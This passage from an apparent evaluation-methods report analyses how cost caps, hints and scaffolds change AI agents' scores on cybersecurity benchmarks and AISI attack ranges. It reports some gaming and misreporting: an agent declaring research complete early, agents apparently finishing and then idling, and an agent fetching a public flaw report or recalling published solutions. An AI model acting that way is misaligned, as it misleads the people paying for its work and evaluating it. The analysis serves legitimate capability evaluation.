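With a $10 cost cap, Opus 4.5 comes third with 19.2%, behind Gemini 3 Pro with 22.6%. Without a cap, Opus reaches 34.1%, the highest in the table. Opus is much more expensive per token than the other models, and more than half of its runs hit the $10 cap. The $10 results alone suggest that Gemini is slightly better at this work, while the uncapped result suggests that Opus is considerably better.

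The comparison is uneven because only Opus ran without the cost cap. Gemini gained 5.2 points when its budget doubled from $5 to $10. If each further doubling added as much, Gemini would need a little over two more to reach 34.1%, and it might have done so without a cap. Gemini's lead at $10 is also small enough to be due to chance. If the tasks are a random sample, that lead is about 1.5 standard errors, whereas Opus's uncapped lead is about 4.5.

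Opus and Sonnet are a fairer example because both ran under every cost cap, and the better choice between them depends on the budget. Sonnet, the cheaper model, is ahead at $1 and $2. Opus is slightly ahead at $5 and far ahead at $10, where Sonnet has almost stopped improving.

Shi and colleagues conclude that extra time brings diminishing returns. Their table supports this for three of the models, which still had the $10 cap during the time experiments, but not for Opus, which had no cost cap. Opus gained 9.3 points between 30 and 60 minutes and 10.9 between 60 and 90. The 90-minute limit was probably cutting off useful work, so the 34.1% result is likely to understate what Opus could do.

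A higher cost cap does not always put the more expensive model ahead. On the full set of 920 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 37.9% to 62.6% when Shi and colleagues removed its cost cap, but that was still below the 65.9% that GPT-5.4 reached within the $10 cap.

The scaffold also affects how much an agent can do on a fixed budget. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 10.6% of tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, and on 5.4% in OpenHands, an open-source one. OpenHands tends to load entire files into the conversation, while Claude Code searches for the relevant lines, so the same $10 pays for less exploration in OpenHands.

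Shi and colleagues also tried spending the money on a second attempt. After a failed run, they gave a new run a summary of the first and an explanation of what had gone wrong. This raised Opus's uncapped score from 34.1% to 41.2% and Sonnet's from 10.6% to 15.4%. They report that second attempts without this guidance overwhelmingly failed because the agents repeated their mistakes. On tasks like these, repeating runs without guidance should therefore raise scores far less than it would if the runs were independent.

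### Spending on puzzles and on investigations

So far the tasks have mostly involved attacking systems or finding flaws. Kassianik and colleagues used the same scaffold to compare how spending affects scores on Cybench puzzles and on the Boss of the SOC investigation. Their main example, DeepSeek v4 Flash, gained about 10 points on Cybench when its spending cap rose from $0.80 to $2.10. On the investigation, doubling the cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

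Even on Cybench, each additional puzzle solved under the higher cap cost roughly 4.5 times as much as the average puzzle solved under the lower cap, and total spending rose by about 60%.

Kassianik and colleagues propose a reason for the difference. On a puzzle, more money lets the agent explore further, run more commands and recover from false starts. In an investigation, the extra money often pays for more log searches after the agent has missed the important field or failed to verify an earlier finding. They conclude that for defence, careful use of tools matters more than a large budget.

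The two DeepSeek results come from different kinds of comparison. For Cybench, the researchers took finished runs and worked out which would have succeeded under a lower cap. For the investigation, they ran the agent twice, doubling the cap the second time. The second run still cost less in total, $39.29 against $43.50. The agent mostly didn't use the extra allowance, so the experiment provides little evidence of what would happen if it did.

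Each investigation run also had to stop after 250 messages, and this limit may have mattered more than the cost cap. DeepSeek reached it in 8 of its 93 runs at the lower cost cap and in 14 at the higher cap. Some of those runs might have reached an answer with more messages. The difference of 0.9 points is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a loss of 4.9 points to a gain of 6.9.

A better test applies the same method to both tasks. Kassianik and colleagues took finished runs and calculated how much each model's score depended on spending above $0.80 per task:

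| Model | Cybench, at $0.80 and at full budget | Investigation, at $0.80 and at full budget |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% and 94.0% | 74.1% and 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% and 74.4% | 91.3% and 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% and 86.4% | 73.0% and 73.0% |

GPT-5.5 goes against the proposed pattern, because it gained more on the investigation than on the Cybench puzzles. It had already reached 91.5% on Cybench at $0.80, so it had little left to gain there. Opus 4.8, by contrast, had little left to gain on the investigation, where it was already above 91%. For these two models, the room left for improvement explains the results at least as well as any difference between attack and defence.

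The main support for the explanation comes from DeepSeek v4 Flash, which had similar room to improve on both tasks but gained 10 points on the puzzles and none on the investigation. GPT-5.5 offers some further support, as more reasoning effort raised its spending on the investigation by 14% but its score by only 0.4 points. Comparisons across models also fit the explanation. Opus 4.8 had the highest investigation score, using 603 tool calls and $28.80, while DeepSeek v4 Pro spent $71.82 and scored 16 points lower. But a better model may need fewer searches, so this comparison doesn't show that searching less would help a weaker one.

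The proposed reason is plausible for some agents, but it is unproven as a general difference between attack and defence. The only data are totals from one old public exercise. To test this, someone would have to read the failed runs and count how often the agent had missed a key piece of evidence before the extra spending began.

### How agents use the budget they have

Agents can stop well short of a spending cap. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agent could check its spending at any time, and the researchers encouraged it to use what was left. Both runs used less than half the money, and the papers' original authors rejected the results. One agent declared its work complete seven hours before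 the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had recommended rejection.

A third run, with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, instead used up the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. These runs show that an agent can see its budget and still manage it badly, though three research runs are not much evidence about security work. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more spending would have fixed the papers, because the reviewers mainly objected to the choice of experiments and the reasoning.

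*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested time management on a larger scale by asking three agents to work for a set period on each of 222 tasks, which included programming, computer use and research. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. When the requested time was 16 times longer, Fable worked only 1.9 times longer on the same task.

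Working longer did not necessarily improve Astra's results. It worked about 12 times longer on the longest requests than on the shortest, but its score rose on only 23% of tasks. In 14 of 158 runs that the researchers could classify, Astra appeared to finish and then ran a command that only waited. A security team that pays for an hour-long run could therefore get much less than an hour of testing.

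Telling an agent its remaining budget seems to help a little. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave web-search agents a running count of the searches and page visits they had left. The count raised accuracy by 1 to 2.6 points across three models and three benchmarks. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 14 searches per question whether its cap was 30 or 100. With the count and a cap of 10, it scored 12.8%, about the same as its 12.6% without the count at a cap of 100, and cost 31% less.

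Given that result, scores at small caps estimated from long runs may be too low, because an agent that knows its budget is small may search more selectively. Kassianik and colleagues hid the cost cap from their agents, so their scores at $0.80 may be lower than a team would get by telling its agent the cap.

Agents are worse at judging how much more of their budget they will need. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded complete runs on puzzles, web searches, software repairs and warehouse planning, then showed each model its own run up to a certain point and asked how much more it would need, or whether success had become impossible. All five models underestimated how much more they would need more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, the models still mostly predicted success after 60% of the budget had been used.

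The models' warnings were still useful. Stopping a run once the model called the task impossible would have saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A security team with a long queue of tasks might accept that trade, but an evaluator measuring the most a model can do should not, because it would count tasks the model could solve as failures.

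Some failures at a cap have causes other than bad budgeting. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had to turn their abilities into cheap tools that others could run at scale, and many hit a cap of 5 million tokens. Some improved substantially when the researchers let them continue, but most runs still fell short of what the underlying model could do directly. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) found that controlling the budget helped unevenly and could not make up for retrieving the wrong information. These experiments mostly involve search, planning and general office or programming work. It is still unclear whether seeing its budget would help an agent get through a long security task.

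### Choosing between large and affordable budgets

Someone assessing how dangerous a model is should pay for long runs. They cost about $10 each, which is little compared with what a successful attack could be worth, so a real attacker would have no reason to stop at 2 million tokens. Tests with small caps also underestimate newer models more than older ones, which makes progress look slower than it is. Token prices tend to fall, so other attackers may soon be able to afford a budget that only a wealthy one can afford now.

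Even a large cap does not settle how much an agent can do. Success on AISI's puzzles was still rising at 50 million tokens, and each further gain takes more tokens than the last. Like a $10 cap, the 50 million limit depends partly on what the evaluator can afford. A very long run may also tell the evaluator less than several shorter ones. For the price of one $10 run, an evaluator could do five $2 runs, which would give some idea of how consistent the agent is.

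Results under a fixed dollar cap are most useful to a security team with a similar budget. If the team can spend $10 on each project, the relevant CyberGym-E2E score is Gemini 3 Pro's 22.6%, not Opus 4.5's 34.1%. However, this ranking can change when prices do. If the provider halved the price of Opus, $10 would buy twice as many tokens, and the order could change even if both models stayed the same. Evaluators who record tokens as well as dollars can recalculate the results when prices change.

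A long run can serve both purposes if the evaluator publishes the success rate at every budget along the way, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend. This costs no more than publishing only the final score, and it works best for tasks that a program can mark. The evaluator should also include a few runs in which the agent knows its actual cap, to check whether that changes its behaviour.

McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that report scores on their five main benchmarks. Of these, 42 gave no token limit, 47 no time limit and 57 no cost cap. Without those figures, a reader can't tell whether a low score means that the agent lacked the ability or that the evaluators stopped it early.

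## Experiments that vary how much the instructions say

An evaluator can make a security task easier without touching the budget by telling the agent more. "More detailed instructions" can mean four different things, and each changes what the score measures. Suppose an agent has to test a company's website (an invented example):

| What the evaluator adds | Example | What the agent no longer has to do |
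|---|---|---|
| A narrower target | "Test the billing page" instead of "test the site" | Decide where to look |
| Information about the flaw | "The billing page doesn't check who is logged in" | Find the flaw |
| A sequence of steps | A list of questions to answer in order, ending with the goal | Plan the work |
| A fixed workflow | A scaffold that always completes a full scan before trying anything else | Decide what to do next |

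A fixed workflow is easy to overlook because it is built into the scaffold rather than written in the prompt. Two agents given the same prompt can therefore have very different amounts of freedom.

### A narrower target

Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* compares a narrow scope with a broad one. The two companies built ten web challenges modelled on real break-ins and gave them to agents running three models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the agents had a single website to attack, they solved nine of the ten challenges. The testers then gave the agents the domain that hosted all the challenges and asked them to find flaws anywhere on it. The agents solved fewer challenges, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much, though still only $1 to $10.

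Wiz Research and Irregular blame the agents' poor prioritization: they jumped between parts of the domain and tested surface-level issues, whereas a human tester narrowed the search as promising signs appeared. That is plausible, but a broad search is also more work for anyone. Separating the two causes would require timing skilled people under both scopes and checking whether their costs rise less than the agents' do.

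A narrower target helps only if it is the right one. In a real incident at a Wiz customer, investigators gave an agent three directories that an earlier scan had found. Nobody told the agent to look only there, but it stayed within those directories, made about 500 tool calls in an hour and found nothing. A human investigator then ran a wider scan and found the exposed page in about five minutes. This is a single case, and the comparison favours the human, who had watched the agent fail and used a list of 350,000 paths, while the earlier scan had used about 60,000.

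*AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago et al., 2026) tested false leads more systematically. It added misleading material to web puzzles, such as a note pointing to a decoy page, and left the real solution unchanged. Agents that still found the flag typically needed 20 more turns and 2,000 more reasoning tokens. Some models were unaffected on some puzzles, while others lost every success they had achieved on the clean version. A wrong hint from the evaluator could do at least as much harm, because an agent has more reason to trust its instructions than a website.

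### Information about the flaw

CyberGym-E2E shows how much easier a task can become when the agent already knows about the flaw. Besides the end-to-end task, Shi and colleagues ran a patch-only version. The agent starts with an input that crashes the program and a log of the crash, and only has to repair the flaw. With the same limits of $10 and 90 minutes, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 82.3% of patch-only tasks and 19.2% of end-to-end tasks. The gap is much smaller for some newer models (all figures in per cent):

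| Model | Patch-only success | End-to-end: caused a crash | End-to-end: full success | Share of crashes that led to full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.3 | 24.9 | 19.2 | 77 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.6 | 29.6 | 22.6 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1 | 39.7 | 37.9 | 95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0 | 47.4 | 43.8 | 92 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 97 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost cap | 85.8 | 66.3 | 62.6 | 94 |

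The top two rows cover the first 615 flaws and the others cover all 920. The last column is full successes divided by crashes. For Opus 4.5, perfect patching would have raised the end-to-end score from 19.2% to only 24.9%, because most of its failures came earlier, in finding and triggering a flaw.

The patch-only version removes work as well as uncertainty, so the agent can spend its whole budget on the repair. When Opus 4.6 could search for longer without the $10 cost cap, its patch-only score rose by less than 2 points, but the gap between the two versions halved from 46 points to 23. The scoring rules also differ, because only the patch-only agent has to fix the documented flaw. A stricter end-to-end rule would widen the gap.

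An evaluator can also add information gradually. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents on 40 flaws in real software, each of which had earned a reward of $10 to $30,485 from a company. The agents had up to three attempts per flaw at each of four levels of information: nothing, the general class of weakness, the class plus the title of the original report, and the full report. Without information, the best agent found 12.5% of the flaws. With the full report, the agents exploited between 32.5% and 67.5% of them.

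The agents' ranking also changed. OpenAI's o3, running in the company's Codex scaffold, came first without information but fourth with the full report. GPT-4.1 found nothing without information and came third with the report. The scores without information are based on at most five flaws, so chance may explain part of the change. Besides a description, the full-report level gave agents a script for checking whether the exploit worked and any details they needed to write it.

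Telling the agents only the class of weakness still raised the total reward value of the different flaws that the eight agents found, from $5,825 to $8,830, although two agents earned less with the hint. Zhang and colleagues point out that there are fewer than 1,000 such classes, so an agent could in principle try them all without a hint. That would take far more computing power than being told the right class, but it shows that computing power can sometimes replace information.

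If an agent has web access, a hint can also change the task from finding a flaw to finding a document about it. One BountyBench report title included the flaw's public identification number. Claude Code used the number to fetch the software project's page about the flaw, and the grader counted the run as a success.

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) compares two settings on 40 serious flaws in web applications. The agent gets no information about the flaw in the zero-day setting, while in the one-day setting it gets the published description, as an attacker would after the flaw becomes public. The description makes the task easier, but the one-day setting is realistic for judging the danger to organisations that are slow to install updates.

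It is unclear how much the description helped. The paper's results section gives top success rates of 13% without the description and 25% with it, but its introduction gives 13% as the top rate with the description. A table in the later paper *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists the original results as 10.0% without the description and 12.5% with it, a difference of one flaw out of 40. The figures in that table provide almost no evidence that the description helped.

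One of the three agents, AutoGPT, even did better without the description. Zhu and colleagues read its logs and found that, without the description, it sometimes exploited an easier flaw than the one described. The grader accepted any successful attack, so following the description could lead the agent to attempt a harder one.

In 2026, agents still often failed when they knew where the flaw was. Liu and colleagues gave agents three levels of information in AgentCyberRange. For web applications, the agent received the site's address alone, the address and the vulnerable pages, or both of these and the type of flaw on each page. GPT-5.5 solved 16.1% of these tasks at the lowest level and 33.0% with more concrete hints. Two-thirds of the web tasks remained unsolved even with the hints, so finding the flaw was not the only obstacle. For attacks inside a network, where the hints include a map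 of the network and specific known flaws, its score rose from 31.7% to 46.3%. Extra information can leave very different amounts of work, depending on what it includes. In CyberGym-E2E, an agent with a working proof of concept usually completed the task.

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, used hints to find out why an agent had missed flaws. Their agent, ARTEMIS, had overlooked four flaws that people found on a university network. They sent it back to look for each one at five hint levels, with up to two hours per attempt:

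| Hint level | Flaws found, out of 4 |
|---|---|
| High | 3 |
| Medium | 2 |
| Low | 2 |
| Informational only | 0 |
| Name of the machine only | 1 |

The agent found each flaw at least once. Lin and colleagues conclude that it could carry out the attacks but had trouble recognising where they would work. The data fit that conclusion but are limited, because the agent made only one attempt per flaw at each hint level. According to the paper's table, the agent found one flaw when told only which machine to test but missed it when given the strongest hint. The paper's text instead lists that flaw as found at the high and medium levels. The table is probably right, because it matches the paper's statement that four attempts ended without a report.

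Attempts that produced more reports were more likely to miss the target, probably because the agent stopped looking for it once it had found something else. The other findings were all minor or unusable. With weak hints, the experiment therefore partly measured whether the agent kept looking after an early result, which is a different skill from recognising a flaw.

### A sequence of steps

Cybench is the clearest test of prescribed steps, although its results are from 2024. Zhang and colleagues divided each of the 40 puzzles into questions that lead to the flag, such as which file contains the login details. In guided runs, the agent answers these questions in order. The guided score counts only the last question, which asks for the flag, so it is comparable with the unguided score. A separate step score gives the share of questions the agent answered correctly. With one attempt per task,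 the results in per cent were:

| Model | Unguided | Guided | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5 | 15.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.5 | 17.5 | 28.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0 | 12.5 | 36.8 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0 | 10.0 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5 | 15.0 | 20.5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5 | 5.0 | 11.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.0 | 7.5 | 8.2 |

Four models scored higher with guidance, one scored the same and three scored lower. Each of the three drops was 2.5 points, the value of one task. Across all eight models, the number of solved tasks rose from 31 to 35 out of 320 attempts, which could easily be chance.

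The turn limits differed between the two modes, which may have hidden some of the benefit of guidance. An unguided agent had 15 turns to use anywhere in the puzzle, while a guided agent had five turns per question. On a puzzle with five questions, the guided agent had 25 turns in total but no more than five for the last part, which was often the hardest.

Guidance looks more useful in a second experiment, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had three attempts at each puzzle in each of four scaffolds, and the best attempt counted. The guided score was higher in six of the eight combinations of model and scaffold and equal in the other two. The largest gains came in a scaffold with a more flexible terminal, where Sonnet went from 20.0% to 27.5% and GPT-4o from 10.0% to 20.0%. With guidance, Sonnet also solved a puzzle that had taken the fastest human team just over two hours, whereas no unguided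 run had solved one that took the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

Models sometimes failed even when they were told the steps. No model solved the hardest puzzle, which requires several insights about cryptography, although the guidance names the right technique. A failure without guidance would be less informative, because the model might not have known which technique to use.

The step score is harder to interpret. In one puzzle, the agent has to say which file contains a certain flaw, and the next question includes the file's name. GPT-4o got the first of these questions wrong and the second right. It scored four out of five on the puzzle, but without the questions it might not have got past its mistake. A step score measures how many steps an agent can complete with corrections along the way, so it overstates how far the agent would get alone.

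Instructions can also rule methods out. In an experiment reported in *CTFusion* (2026), researchers tested an agent on NYU CTF Bench, a set of university-level puzzles, and told it not to use prior knowledge of the puzzle and to "rely only on your own reasoning". Its success rate fell from 13.6% to 9.7%, or from 49 to 35 successes in 360 attempts. The researchers treat the drop as a sign that the agent had been recalling published solutions. But the agent might also have stopped using legitimate general knowledge, and the drop is only about 1.6 standard errors if the two sets of attempts are independent. Even so, a sentence or two in a prompt may change a score by a quarter, so evaluators should publish the full prompt.

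### A workflow fixed by the scaffold

In the study of the university network, one agent, Incalmo, ran on software that fixed the order of its work in a set graph of tasks. It stalled during early reconnaissance and reported nothing, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the rigid graph.

The same model, GPT-5, did better in other scaffolds. On a scale that combines the difficulty and severity of the findings, it scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent, the scaffold from Cybench. ARTEMIS specifies much less in advance. A supervising agent keeps and revises its own task list and starts helper agents. A separate module writes each helper's instructions. These are detailed too, but the system writes them after seeing the network.

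This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a rigid workflow. Incalmo accepts only a list of targets, so it didn't receive the full instructions that most of the other agents had. Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes, while the ARTEMIS score covers ten hours. Each scaffold had only one run with GPT-5, and a stall can come from an ordinary software fault. The safest conclusion is that a fixed workflow can fail completely in an environment its designers didn't plan for.

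On Cybench, GPT-5 scored 48.6% with the ARTEMIS scaffold and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference of about one puzzle. ARTEMIS nearly tripled the score on a large network but made almost no difference on these short puzzles, where there is little to organise. An evaluator who chose a scaffold by its puzzle scores would have little reason to prefer ARTEMIS.

A scaffold can also help with one task and hinder another. In BountyBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 60% of flaws using a custom scaffold and 87.5% using Claude Code. But it exploited 67.5% using the custom scaffold and 57.5% using Claude Code. The custom scaffold, based on the one from Cybench, stopped the model after 50 calls. Claude Code had no such limit and came with tools for editing code, which probably explains its lead in repairs.

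Scaffolds also have their own standing instructions, which can affect whether the agent does the work. OpenAI's o3 refused 14.1% of the time in Codex but only 0.37% in the custom BountyBench scaffold. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because Codex's built-in instructions require safe behaviour. On the university network, Claude Code refused the job, while ARTEMIS never refused with the same underlying model.

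### Prescribed methods and open tasks

The best argument for prescribing steps is that it makes weak or similar agents easier to compare. Unguided, o1-preview solved four Cybench puzzles and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved three. At a success rate of 10% on 40 puzzles, the standard error is almost 5 points, so that difference is too small to rank them. Their step scores of 46.8% and 11.7% separate them clearly. Steps also show a developer what to fix, and they test whether an agent can carry out a known method, which is all that some jobs require, such as checking the same list of weaknesses every month.

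This advantage shrinks as agents improve. Zhang and colleagues predicted that the levels with more information would become too easy and that those with less would then separate agents better. CyberGym-E2E's results match that prediction. With the $10 cap, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are within about 4 points of each other on patch-only tasks but 28 points apart on end-to-end tasks.

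Open tasks test whether an agent can choose a method and change it when it fails, which tasks with prescribed steps don't test. For this reason, Irregular's private benchmark, *CyScenarioBench*, has three levels: single skills, sequences of steps, and whole simulated attacks with several possible routes. Irregular reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or recover from their own errors. It concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate the risk from these models. But its evidence suggests that such tests overestimate the risk, because they don't reveal these failures.

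Prescribed steps can also penalise an agent for finding a better route. A rule that required agents to use the described flaw would have given AutoGPT no credit for the easier way it found into some web applications. A similar rule would have excluded more than half of Opus 4.5's end-to-end successes in CyberGym-E2E, because in those it repaired a different flaw from the documented one.

Another argument for open tasks is that someone can write a list of correct steps only after solving the task. No such list exists for an unknown flaw in live software, so guided scores can't directly show how an agent would do on the targets that matter most.

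The main weakness of open tasks is that failures are hard to interpret. The agent may have looked in the wrong place, missed the flaw, failed to exploit it, given up or run out of time. Luck also affects open tasks more, because an early choice of direction can decide the outcome, so evaluators need more runs to get a stable average.

Evaluators can recover much of the missing detail without telling the agent anything more. CyberGym-E2E checks each stage of an open task separately, so Shi and colleagues could tell that finding the flaw was the main obstacle. Milestones work best when they record a result, such as a crash or access to a machine. If they record a particular method, an agent that uses a different one will seem to have made no progress.

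For tasks without such checks, an evaluator can label the run afterwards. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) checks each run's record for where the flag first appeared. A run counts as a genuine solution only if the flag came from the target after a demonstrated attack. Other labels cover flags the agent looked up elsewhere and flags that appear only in its reasoning. A joint study by government AI institutes, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), examines behaviour more broadly, including whether the agent tried several approaches and whether it declared the task impossible. Such labels can explain a failure, but they can't show what the agent would have done with help.

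Reporting scores with and without guidance on the same tasks helps show why an agent fails. An agent that fails alone but succeeds once it knows the flaw is weak at searching. If it fails even when given the steps, it can't carry out the method, and a better plan wouldn't help. Supporting either conclusion requires the same total budget for both versions of a task and several runs of each, which none of the guided experiments described here fully provides.

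The open score is the better guide to what an agent can do without supervision. The guided score is more relevant when a skilled person, whether on a security team or an attacker, directs the agent, or when the details of a flaw are already public. An evaluator who publishes only one should choose the open score with milestones, because it shows where the agent got stuck without helping it.

Guided versions take a long time to prepare. Setting up the application and reproducing the attack alone took Zhu and colleagues 5 to 24 hours of work per flaw. Developers of a benchmark with hundreds of tasks could write guided versions for only a random sample, which would be enough to estimate the average gap between the two scores.

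## Repeated attempts on simulated company networks

Cyber ranges are among the most open-ended of the prepared tasks, because the agent gets a goal and a network and has to work out the steps itself. They can take months to build, so evaluators have only a few and run each one repeatedly. In spring 2026, the best agents finished AISI's range for a small, weakly defended company network in some of their runs. By December, AISI reported that two newer agents had finished a better-defended network in every completed run.

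### What a range adds to a single puzzle

AISI used to adapt public capture-the-flag puzzles for its tests. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the institute's move to ranges, Ghanem (2025) argues that such puzzles lack realism and complexity and represent defensive monitoring poorly.

According to AISI, experts arrange the flaws in a range into chains of attack steps, so the order of the work matters. If a password on the first machine opens the fifth, an agent that overlooks it can't continue, and one that finds it may need it hours later, after the scaffold has summarised the run several times. A network also contains many machines and files that are useless to an attacker, whereas most of what comes with a puzzle is there for a reason. A range therefore tests much more directly than a puzzle does whether an agent notices a dead end and turns back.

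However, a range produces few results. Five attempts at each of AISI's 71 puzzles give 355 outcomes, while five attempts at a range give only five, all from the same network.

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small company, along a route that the designers planted. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. McFadyen and colleagues analysed five runs by each of five models released between September 2025 and April 2026. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, twice the limit for the puzzles. The software reported to the agent whether the whole attack was complete, but not its progress along the way. Each run's score was the share of the 32 steps completed.

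According to AISI, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. This budget is about 1.5 million tokens per hour of expert time, consistent with AISI's rough figure of millions of tokens for an hour-long task. None of these models would have finished under the 2.5-million-token cap that AISI used for its earlier time horizons.

Three of the five models were still completing more steps as they approached 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview, had levelled off. According to McFadyen and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview levelled off at a high average, though short of all 32 steps. Five runs are too few to be sure, but if this pattern is real, Mythos Preview's unfinished runs were stuck and more tokens would not have helped.

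The average share of steps completed can be much higher than the share of runs that finish the attack. Suppose three out of five runs complete all 32 steps and the other two stop after step 20. The average is 85%, but only 60% of the runs reach the goal. Counting finished attacks is the stricter measure, although an attacker who got 20 steps into a real network might already have done harm.

AISI reported the first completions, by Mythos Preview, in April 2026. That version finished 3 of 10 attempts, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. A newer version finished 6 of 10, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first to pass Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, completing 3 of 10 attempts.

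These rates are very uncertain because each is based on ten attempts. Two equally good versions of a model would often differ by three successes, so the rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement by itself. The Cooling Tower results are further evidence of improvement.

If the improvement is real, it need not reflect a large change in skill. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard and a failure at any of them ends the run. An agent that gets through each step 96.3% of the time, counting any retries, would finish 30% of its runs. Raising its success rate per step to 98.4% would double the share of runs it finishes to 60%.

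Repeated runs on a simulated network also differ from repeated attacks on a real company. If runs are independent, an agent that finishes 60% of them has an 84% chance of succeeding at least once in two runs. But each run starts on a fresh copy of the network. A real attacker can't reset the target, and a failed first attempt may have locked an account, crashed a service or alerted someone. The 84% figure applies better to an attacker who moves on to another company with similar weaknesses.

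### Zero Energy

The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had saturated AISI's puzzles. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design.

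Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI explains in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the network has no deliberately planted route. If every agent had failed, nobody could have told whether the agents were weak or the network was secure. Once one agent gets through, a route must exist, and the other agents' failures become better evidence of their limits.

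AISI tested three OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra, its predecessor, solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every time. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

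GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both cost roughly $10 to $11 an hour, so the newer model was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some press coverage compared those five hours with the five months it took to build the test. Thesis9 points out that this compares passing a test with building one, and doesn't show how long a human attacker would need.

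The medians also show how much the agents' perfect scores, and so their apparent reliability, depend on the time allowed. If AISI had stopped every run after 15 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded in at most 6 of its 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in at most 5 of 11.

AISI reports that both Astra models did what it calls "original and experimental security research", in which they formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before. This suggests that the agents did not succeed simply by recognising a familiar exercise, which bears on whether the result would carry over to other networks. AISI also says the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of the company's framework for dangerous capabilities. One criterion for that tier is that a model, given only a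 high-level goal, can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish.

### What 12 successes in 12 runs support

The table gives the exact 95% interval for the true success rate in each series of runs:

| Range | Agent | Runs completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
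| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in a row therefore support a true success rate of at least about 74% on this one network under the test conditions. At 74%, the agent would still fail about one run in four, so the result doesn't establish near-certain success.

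Succeeding 12 times in a row sets the Astra models apart from the spring's agents, because an agent with a true success rate of 60% would do so in only about one in 460 series of 12 attempts. The networks differ, but AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones, which makes the higher success rate more impressive. AISI can't say how much harder it is.

Leaving out GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run is reasonable if the fault was unrelated to the agent's actions. If the run counted as a failure, the lower end of the interval would fall from 72% to 62%.

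### How the test conditions affect the result

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. This was the right choice for measuring ability, because refusals would have hidden it, but the result overstates what someone could do with the public version. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards, and it plans to offer a more permissive version only to approved security users.

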